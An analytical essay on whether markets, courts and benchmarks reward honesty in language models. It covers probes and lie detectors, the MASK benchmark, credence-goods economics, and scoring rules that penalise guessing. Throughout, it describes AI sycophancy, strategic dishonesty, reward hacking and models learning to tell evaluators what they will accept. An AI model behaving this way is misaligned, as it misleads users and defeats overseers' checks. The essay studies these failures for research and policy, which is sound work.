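# Market and legal incentives for truthful AI, and what they miss

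## Truthfulness, honesty and measured accuracy

Companies that build and sell AI systems have commercial and legal reasons to want the output to be true. Customers abandon a product that misinforms them, public tests rank competing systems, and newspapers report embarrassing failures. People whom a system has defamed or misled can sue, and consumer protection agencies can act against deceptive products. All of these pressures depend on somebody noticing a fault. A wrong date is easy to notice, but a correct figure that the system had no grounds for, or a missing fact that would have changed the reader's mind, is much harder to notice, and it is far from clear that any of these pressures discourage such faults.

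Truthfulness, honesty and measured accuracy are easy to confuse. Truthfulness is saying things that are true. Honesty is saying what one believes to be true, with the confidence one has in it, and not trying to mislead through true statements or omissions. Measured accuracy is the share of a system's answers judged correct, whether by a test, customer, journalist or court. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word.

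### Five answers to one question

Imagine the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants to borrow €80,000 to open a second shop in a neighbouring town. She pastes her business plan into a chatbot and asks whether it is sound. The plan depends on forty repairs a week, and at thirty the money runs out in the seventh month. She might get at least five kinds of reply.

The chatbot could answer that the town has no repair shop, so forty a week is realistic. Every document in its training data supports that, but a competitor opened last month, so the reply is an honest mistake. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a football referee who makes the same kind of mistake. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats their call when they are wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes,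 so he overrules them and also makes an honest mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a speaker with enough information to settle the question and enough capability to use it, but nobody has that much information about a shop that does not exist yet.

The chatbot might instead state that repair shops in towns of this size average forty-one repairs a week. Nothing in the plan or the training data supports the figure, and another run might have produced twenty-five. If forty-one happens to be right, the reply is truthful and would pass a fact-check, but it is still dishonest because it expresses confidence that the system had no basis for. A wrong figure would have been a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. The same process produces the lucky guess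 and the hallucination, but a fact-check would flag only the hallucination.

A more careful-looking reply might point out that cycling in the town is growing, that rents there are low and that her first shop makes a profit. All of this is true, but it leaves out the seventh month. The reply would still count as honest under a definition that ruled out only false statements. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) uses a wider definition, which also rules out answers that are strategically incomplete or that distort the system's confidence to win approval.

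Chatbots can also be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true. A chatbot might call a user's plan for a shop excellent and ready for the bank, although it would have warned about cash if the user had presented the plan as a stranger's. The praise may still turn out to be right, since the shop may prosper. Kazeev and Phan would grade advice on a business plan by whether the business survives, not by whether the user liked the answer. But they warn that a system graded only on outcomes could learn to leave out good news so that people abandon doomed plans, which would be deceiving users for their own benefit. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on how a system may pursue good results, not as something it may trade for them.

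Finally, the chatbot could put the chance of surviving the first year at about 40%, point to the seventh month, and say that it does not know how many repairs the town generates. Saying "I don't know", or declining to answer, is called abstention. The 40% is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A single forecast cannot show whether the system is calibrated, but if it is, about 40% of all the plans it gives that figure should survive. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every plan the average survival rate would be calibrated and nearly useless.

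This last reply can score worst on measured accuracy. If the shop survives, a grader who checks only the forecast's direction will mark the 40% forecast wrong and give the flattery full marks. The abstention earns nothing on a test that counts only right answers, so such tests reward guessing. Abstention does not prove honesty either, because a system can output "I don't know" to a question it answers correctly when the wording changes.

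### How a language model comes to produce falsehoods

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, software feeds the model the opening of a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text that isn't labelled true or false. The model picks up spelling and grammar because they follow regular patterns, but a fact such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to unavoidable errors at this stage, even if the text itself contains no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used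 chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and confidently getting three different titles, all wrong. In the second stage, fine-tuning, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate higher. This makes the model more useful in conversation but also, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) puts it, better at telling users what they want to hear. Hallucination is not inevitable, OpenAI points out, because a model can abstain, but somebody has to reward it for abstaining.

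*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 conference participants contributed, reports that the most advanced models hallucinate less than before. It also reports that researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty, in which a system gives false information because doing so serves a broader goal. This description assumes that the system had a view of what was true and contradicted it.

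### Whether a model has beliefs to be honest about

Some researchers argue that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so it does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Whether any given model does so is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in two ways.

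One way to find out what a language model believes is to examine its internal computation. Economists learn what a person believes by offering bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that it would care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect every number in the model's computation. They train a probe, a small separate program that takes some of those numbers as input and classifies the sentence the model is processing as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating the signal that a probe finds as a belief, each a matter of degree. Roughly, the signal should track the truth (accuracy), respect the logical relations between sentences (coherence), work across different subjects (uniformity), and help determine what the model outputs (use).

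Probes have had trouble meeting these conditions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and it separated true from false almost perfectly. In the model's early layers, though, the same probe got negated sentences backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It was apparently responding to the form of the sentence. Probes did better in later layers, but became unreliable when judging a statement required counting or arithmetic, which is most of what judging a business plan involves. The models were small by today's standards, so larger ones may behave differently. It is also unclear which internal signal to trust. *Not One Belief* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the signal for whether an answer is accurate is nearly unrelated to the signal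 behind the confidence a model expresses in words.

The most direct test of the approach is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. Earlier experiments did not establish whether models were lying. A model trained to state that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim or have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that wrote a fact or a habit into their private reasoning text and then denied it in the answer. Detectors that used internal signals or output probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, where 0.5 is chance, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A second AI model that examined the reasoning text scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and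 colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

The other approach uses behaviour alone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it either way. They first put the model in a situation that favours a false answer, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide, and then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, they count a lie. If the neutral answer is itself wrong, they count an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before and their scores are out of date, but the result shows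 that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. The test covers only false statements, so the reply that left out the seventh month would pass.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether models' answers are consistent enough to count as beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 differently framed questions about each case: state a probability, decide whether to test the patient, accept or refuse a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with one number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. A higher number had to make each "yes" more likely, according to a simple formula. This worked well for the most capable models. A number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others with a score of 0.8 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance), and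 for the best models a plain request for a probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. In two models examined further, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a case depended on the line of reasoning the model happened to generate first, so two runs of the same model could hold different views of the same case.

Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open, and studying incentives probably doesn't require an answer. What a system "takes to be true" can be defined as the answer it gives consistently across rephrasings when nothing in the prompt favours one answer. This definition has a serious gap, because a system that developers had trained to give the same false answer to every phrasing would count as honest.

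### Negligent falsehoods

That gap is one reason *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes regulating truthfulness, with honesty in a supporting role. The paper predates ChatGPT, but its proposal is still the most detailed standard for AI statements in general. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". This is looser than a ban on all false statements. Nobody always knows what is false, so the standard applies to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. AI systems can't always know either, so a system is at fault only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and how strict the field is, but not why the system made the statement. This resembles negligence in law, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company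 would, and the standard would become stricter as the technology improves.

Evans and colleagues define an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, a standard they think is hard to enforce for several reasons. A developer who wanted a system that could lie could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. A large system may also have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false, so that no identifiable part contradicts its own beliefs. And if inspectors check only for honesty, developers who gain from false statements have an incentive to produce systems that believe them, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises work by Slocum and colleagues that makes this more plausible. They found that fine-tuning can implant false facts that then behave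 much like genuine knowledge, though facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle. A truthfulness standard closes the strategic delusion loophole because evaluators compare the system's statements with the world.

The standard gives mixed results for the bicycle shop. It excuses the honest mistake, unless the chatbot could have looked up the new competitor, and it accepts the calibrated answer. The flattery could count as an overconfident verdict, though "excellent" is vague enough to argue about. The lucky guess may violate the standard, since a claim can be unacceptably likely to be false given what the system had to go on, but an evaluator who looks up the figure and finds it correct has little reason to object. The true but slanted selection is allowed, because misleading truths were deliberately left out of the standard as too hard to define.

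Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer to that last problem, which they call truthfulness amplification. The owner could ask the AI whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind, and a false "no" would itself be a negligent falsehood. This seems likely to help people who are already suspicious, but someone who has just received three encouraging facts about her plan may see no reason to ask.

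The other worry about the standard is that somebody has to decide what is true, and governments or other interests could capture whoever decides. Evans and colleagues take this worry seriously, so they would let systems state unpopular views with suitable uncertainty and would concentrate penalties on claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth.

### The parties and the pressures on them

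Under this proposal, responsibility for a negligent falsehood falls on the developer who built a careless system or on whoever instructed it to mislead. Existing markets and laws put pressure on more people to make AI truthful. A developer is a company that makes a model, and a deployer offers it to others in a product or service. OpenAI is both when it sells ChatGPT, while a bank that puts another company's model on its website is only a deployer.

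| Party | Example | Pressures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that trains the model | Test rankings, competition, press coverage, defamation suits, consumer protection law |
| Deployer | Bank with a chatbot on its website | Lost customers, consumer protection law, claims by misled users |
| Professional user | Lawyer who files a chatbot's text in court | Court sanctions, professional discipline, clients' claims |
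| Reader | Shop owner who relies on the answer | Her own losses; she can switch, complain or sue if she discovers the problem |
| Person spoken about | Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal | Damage to reputation; can sue for defamation if he learns of the statement |

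## The argument that incentives reach only what can be observed

The general argument that all of these pressures miss a large part of honesty has three premises. First, a reward or penalty affects only conduct that somebody detects, traces to a responsible party and acts on. Second, much dishonesty leaves nothing to detect. Third, a company's work on visible accuracy can displace work on honesty. The first two premises are enough to show that markets and courts leave much of honesty unrewarded. If the third is also true, they could be reducing honesty.

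### When a falsehood pays

Suppose a developer could stop its chatbot from inventing market statistics, but the work would cost €500,000. If the company leaves the problem alone, it keeps the money and takes a risk. Someone might notice an invented figure and trace it to the company, and a customer, regulator or court might then do something about it. In general, a falsehood pays when

gain > chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of sanction × loss

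where each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. Say the chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, and the loss would be €20 million. The three chances multiply to 1%, so the expected loss is €200,000 and the company does better by leaving the problem alone. Doubling the penalty doesn't change that, but tripling the chance of detection does, because the expected loss rises to €600,000. If the chance of detection is zero, no penalty is large enough. Economists analyse crime in much the same way, and the fines that courts impose on lawyers for citing cases a chatbot made up offer a real test of the comparison, since anyone can look up a case.

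This calculation matters even if nobody does it. A developer may never decide to allow flattery, but if the people who rate answers during fine-tuning don't notice it, or like it, training will push the model towards it. Detection here means that a rater spots the flattery in the minute or two they spend on an answer.

The faults in the replies to the bicycle shop owner differ greatly in how easily she can detect them. She can catch the invented average of forty-one repairs only if it is wrong. She sees the effect of leaving out the seventh month when the money runs out, but she may blame the new competitor, the weather or herself, and everything in the saved conversation is true. To catch the flattery, she would have had to submit the plan again as a stranger's and compare the two answers.

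### Answers as credence goods

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe how economists came to sort products by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers already know what petrol is like, inspect clothes before buying them, and learn whether a wine is good by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Surgery is a standard example, since a patient who feels fine after having an appendix removed doesn't know whether it was diseased.

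A chatbot offers several of these at once. The user can see the length and tone of an answer immediately, and can test whether code runs. Advice on a business plan is much closer to surgery, because the owner sees how her shop does but never how it would have done with better advice. But she will probably judge the chatbot by the answers she can check. If it fixed her website last week, she has some reason to trust its programming, but much less reason to trust its advice about cash flow.

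Dulleck and colleagues describe ways a garage can cheat a car owner, and each has a rough equivalent in AI answers. The mechanic can do too little to fix the car, just as the chatbot did too little when it skipped the seventh month. He can replace parts that were fine, and a chatbot can pad a simple answer with unnecessary analysis. He can also charge for a filter he never changed, just as an AI system might report that it checked five sources after opening one. Dulleck and colleagues cite some evidence that customers' ignorance matters in such markets. In a Swiss study, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

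Buyers' ignorance also affects which products companies offer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows this with used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at any lower price, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concludes that dishonest dealing costs more than the money cheated customers lose, because it also drives out honest businesses.

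The same could happen to a developer that spends money on making its chatbot admit doubt. Buyers can't tell whether a rival chatbot's confidence is justified, so they won't pay extra for one that admits doubt. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's model to AI companies' claims to be responsible, which buyers discount equally because they can't verify them, and proposes independent certification. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that publishes little avoids that risk.

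The analogy isn't perfect. The market for chatbots has not collapsed, probably because users can check enough of the answers to find the product worth having. Akerlof's car owners also know the quality of what they are selling, whereas a developer often can't tell whether its own model is honest, because lie detectors work poorly. In Akerlof's analysis, when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. That is better than collapse, but a developer whose model is more honest than average still earns nothing extra for it.

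### Whether accuracy and honesty compete

The argument so far is only that honesty goes unrewarded. Economists have a standard model for the separate question of whether rewarding accuracy reduces honesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that either side could be right, depending on whether teaching tested and untested skills make each other harder or easier.

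Their model can be cut down to two tasks and applied to an AI developer. Let x be its effort on measured accuracy and y its effort on honesty. The effort costs

½(x² + y²) + kxy

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The market pays β for each unit of effort on accuracy and nothing for honesty. The developer also has its own motive to be honest, perhaps because its staff care about honesty, and the model values this motive at γ per unit of effort on honesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay.

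The outcome depends on k, which lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, work on accuracy makes a further unit of honesty harder to produce, and the tasks are substitutes. If k is negative, it makes honesty easier, and the tasks are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction in explaining how one dimension of an AI system's output can depend on another.

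The developer chooses x and y to make βx + γy, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings in exactly what it costs:

β = x + ky

γ = y + kx

Solving these two equations gives

x = (β − kγ)/(1 − k²)

y = (γ − kβ)/(1 − k²)

With γ fixed at 1, a stronger reward for accuracy has these effects:

| How the tasks interact | Reward for accuracy (β) | Effort on accuracy (x) | Effort on honesty (y) |
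|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| They support each other (k = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| They support each other (k = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, raising the reward by half cuts effort on honesty by half, and at β = 2 the developer stops working on honesty. When the tasks support each other, the same raise increases honesty even though honesty itself isn't rewarded. Effort on accuracy rises in all three cases, so someone who sees only rising test scores can't tell whether honesty is rising or falling.

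Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly ask what an employer should pay. Suppose accuracy and honesty are each worth 1 per unit to the public, and ignore measurement error. The best reward for accuracy, β, is then 1 − k, which is 0.5 if the tasks compete and 1.5 if they support each other. In an extreme version, a builder renovating a house can divide his attention freely between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and courtesy and good advice, which she can't. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to give all his attention to finishing on time, so a fixed fee is best. For AI companies, though, β results from the separate decisions of customers, test designers and courts, and none of them can adjust the total as a single employer could.

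Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer can follow this advice by making a separate team, with its own budget, responsible for honesty. That protects the team's time, but it still trains the same model as the other teams, so one team's training can undo another's.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the harmful case is inevitable for AI. They start from assumptions that are hard to dispute: an answer has many aspects, any evaluation covers only some of them, training responds to the evaluation, and computation is finite. They prove from these that a trained system puts less effort into the unevaluated aspects than its designer would want. They also explain sycophancy this way: if raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasant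 wrong one, the evaluation gives too much weight to users' satisfaction, and the system puts too much effort into pleasing them.

The proof also assumes that each unit of effort improves one aspect of quality and comes out of a fixed budget, which limits its generality. Accuracy and honesty then compete by assumption, and the helpful case in the table cannot occur. Wang and Huang's point about tools does not depend on these assumptions. A system that uses tools can make mistakes with each tool and each pair of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Even if only a fixed share of those pairs matter, evaluators have to expand their work roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up. If they don't, the share of the system's conduct that they check falls towards zero.

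The sign of k probably differs between kinds of honesty. A model that looks facts up makes fewer errors and gains less by bluffing, and a model with a good internal estimate of how reliable its answers are can use it both to answer well and to express doubt. But warnings lengthen answers that users may want short, and a model that abstains gives up points it might have won by guessing. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute while honesty fell. This is consistent with the two competing but doesn't establish it, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides how strongly they were rewarded for accuracy.

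### Whether repeat business punishes deceit

One objection is that AI companies want their customers to come back. Akerlof himself notes that a brand name lets buyers retaliate, because they can stop buying. For a company with millions of subscribers, the loss in the four-factor comparison is large even if the chance of detection is small.

Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 participants. Sellers set one price for a high-quality treatment and another for a low-quality one. Customers decided whether to buy without knowing which they needed. The seller then learned which treatment the customer needed and chose which one to provide and which price to charge. A customer who needed the better treatment and didn't get it earned nothing and still had to pay. Participants played 16 rounds.

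Sellers gave too little treatment to 53% of the customers who needed the better one when customers couldn't recognise them from earlier rounds, and to 56% when customers could. Reputation did reduce overcharging, from 88% to 62%, though that is still high. It didn't reduce undertreatment, even though these customers, unlike the shop owner, could tell from their earnings straight away that they had received too little. In the markets without recognisable sellers, undertreated customers traded in 32% of the following rounds, against 57% after an adequate treatment. But they were avoiding sellers in general, so the honest ones lost business too, much as in Akerlof's model.

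Liability worked. When the rules obliged sellers to provide a sufficient treatment, participants achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, up from 18%. But the experimenters could enforce this rule perfectly. Erlei and Meub (2026) note in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* that an expert's fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove in real markets, so the first premise applies to liability too. Even in the laboratory, sellers under this rule overcharged 75% of the time, because it covered only the quality of the treatment.

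Erlei and Meub ran a similar market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an older model, playing both the sellers and the customers. Prices fell over the 16 rounds, so customers mostly kept buying even though sellers kept defrauding them. Making sellers recognisable changed the results only slightly, and sometimes for the worse. The AI customers considered how high the prices were but overlooked which treatment those prices gave the seller a reason to choose. In single-round markets between AI systems, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found no successful trade without liability, whatever goal the researchers gave the model. Erlei and Meub found one exception, in which sellers instructed to maximise everyone's total earnings attracted customers with ruinously low prices.

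Some sellers were honest without any of these incentives. In Dulleck and colleagues' unregulated, anonymous market, 27% of sellers gave every customer the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub almost eliminated fraud by instructing the AI sellers to care about others' earnings. In the multitask model, both are cases of a high γ. They show that sellers can be honest even when their honesty can't be observed, but the market did not produce that honesty, and customers had little means of finding the honest sellers.

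Repeat business does work better for products that customers can judge after use. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation improved the quality of such goods, and competition improved it further. AI answers may also be easier to investigate than a garage's work. A mechanic repairs a particular car once, but a researcher can give a chatbot the same business plan a thousand times, half the time as the user's own and half as a stranger's, and publish the difference. Such a test can reveal flattery that no individual customer would notice. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that AI dishonesty will stay hidden, though it only helps with the kinds that somebody has thought to test for.

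### What a reliable checker can and cannot do

A deeper objection is that incentives can discourage dishonesty without anyone detecting it. Friedl and colleagues return to their football referee and suppose that an infallible video review checks every call after the match and that he earns a reward for each correct one. He can't do better than to call what he thinks most likely, so the reward encourages honesty without the reviewers needing to know what he believed.

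This is a serious problem for the argument, because it means a lucky guess can go unpunished without making guessing a good strategy. Over thousands of questions, a chatbot that invents figures will be right less often than one that reports its best estimate. But the objection has a limit even with a perfect checker. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the speaker thinks most probable. A referee who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure make the same call and earn the same reward, so neither has an incentive to reveal how confident he is.

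Real checkers also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Suppose the referee is 80% sure that a player is offside, and the video review gets one call in ten wrong at random. The chance that the review will agree with "offside" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The referee still does best by calling what he believes, though the review will confirm his call slightly less often than an error-free review would.

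Suppose a badly placed camera makes every level player on the left wing look offside. A referee who learns this will earn more by calling those players offside, even while believing they are onside. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their technical conditions, the same happens in AI training whenever the checker's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn. Every sufficiently capable system then becomes what they call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the checker would accept, whatever the system itself believes. More capability makes this worse, because a weaker system might never discover the pattern.

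The risk would remain even if the checker made no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's accurate verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. The system might have learned to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. Either way, it would give the same answers in training, and the difference would show only when the code contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If nothing in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the system is to learn to predict the engineer. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings as well as its answers, but customers and courts mostly have only the answers to go on.

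Friedl and colleagues also distinguish training from the schemes that economists design to make people reveal what they know. An auction can get bidders to state their true valuations because the winner receives the object. A chatbot talking to the shop owner usually receives nothing for its answer, right or wrong. It acts on habits formed under earlier rewards, so its honesty with her depends on what it learned from those rewards.

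## Benchmarks and leaderboards: when guessing pays

Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare models, provide some of the rewards that shape a chatbot's habits. A benchmark can influence a model even if nobody trains on its questions because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers use the scores to choose between data, designs and training methods. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

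### Why developers compete on scores

Few buyers can test a dozen models on their own work, so many look at published rankings. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* says developers and corporate buyers closely watch the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company whose Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites another Artificial Analysis index as a selling point, and competitors use the rankings against each other. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a new Meta model overtook all of Google's on the Intelligence Index, and Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?"

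The leading models are also close together, so small gains matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. On a standard Elo scale, as used in chess, a 25-point gap means voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. When the competition is this close, a developer has little reason to give up two points of accuracy for a model that guesses less.

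Companies can also choose which number to publish. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini 3 Pro's improvement in factuality as a rise in accuracy from 54.5% to 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the model didn't give the right answer on a different test, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, the same rate as its predecessor.

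### Why rare facts produce errors

The tendency to guess begins in pretraining. To show why, Kalai and colleagues compare producing text with an easier task, sorting responses into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting: count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. A model that produced only valid responses would therefore also have to be a good sorter. Leaving out some small correction terms, they prove that

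rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

Sorting mistakes are unavoidable for patternless facts the model hasn't seen, such as a birthday with one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will belong to people who weren't in the sample. Asked about one of these people, the model still produces a date because it has learned that a date usually follows such a question. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which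 appear in the training text over and over.

The result applies to models that fit their training text well. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate human writing very poorly. The result also doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references to them, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Developers have found many ways to reduce hallucination after pretraining, but it persists, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how benchmarks grade the resulting models.

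### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a benchmark asks for a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing is never worse than abstaining and almost always better.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading, as two of OpenAI's older models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

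Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they surveyed grade answers as right or wrong. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI listed ten influential benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but adding another would have little effect on a developer whose other benchmarks all reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue for changing the main benchmarks.

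The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to take off points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the test's designer chooses. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain. The penalty is 1 point with t = 0.5 and 9 points with t = 0.9. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the test measures plain accuracy.

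No single t suits every question, because making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, and benchmark designers could keep their existing questions.

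They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading the safeguard lowered every model's score, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer judged on accuracy would have left it out. When the question included a stated one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

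Most of that reversal came from the penalty itself, not from announcing it. With a one-point penalty that the question didn't mention, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score even more, from 0.05 to 0.28. The announcement did matter for GPT-5 without the safeguard, which scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. At announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They could follow an instruction to be careful, but they were not nearly careful enough for penalties that large.

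### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that penalises errors. Its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), says the major benchmarks perpetuate hallucination by giving developers a reason to have their models attempt every question. It makes an exception for work such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. All but three models in the first round gave more wrong answers than right ones.

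The company reports accuracy, a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions) and a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. So the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Consider two systems that each face 100 questions:

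| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57% | 37/43 = 86% | 20 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 5/55 = 9% | 40 |

A ranks first on accuracy, but B ranks first when each error loses a point. A is wrong on 37% of all the questions and 39% of the 94 it answered, though the 86% is easy to misread as its error rate.

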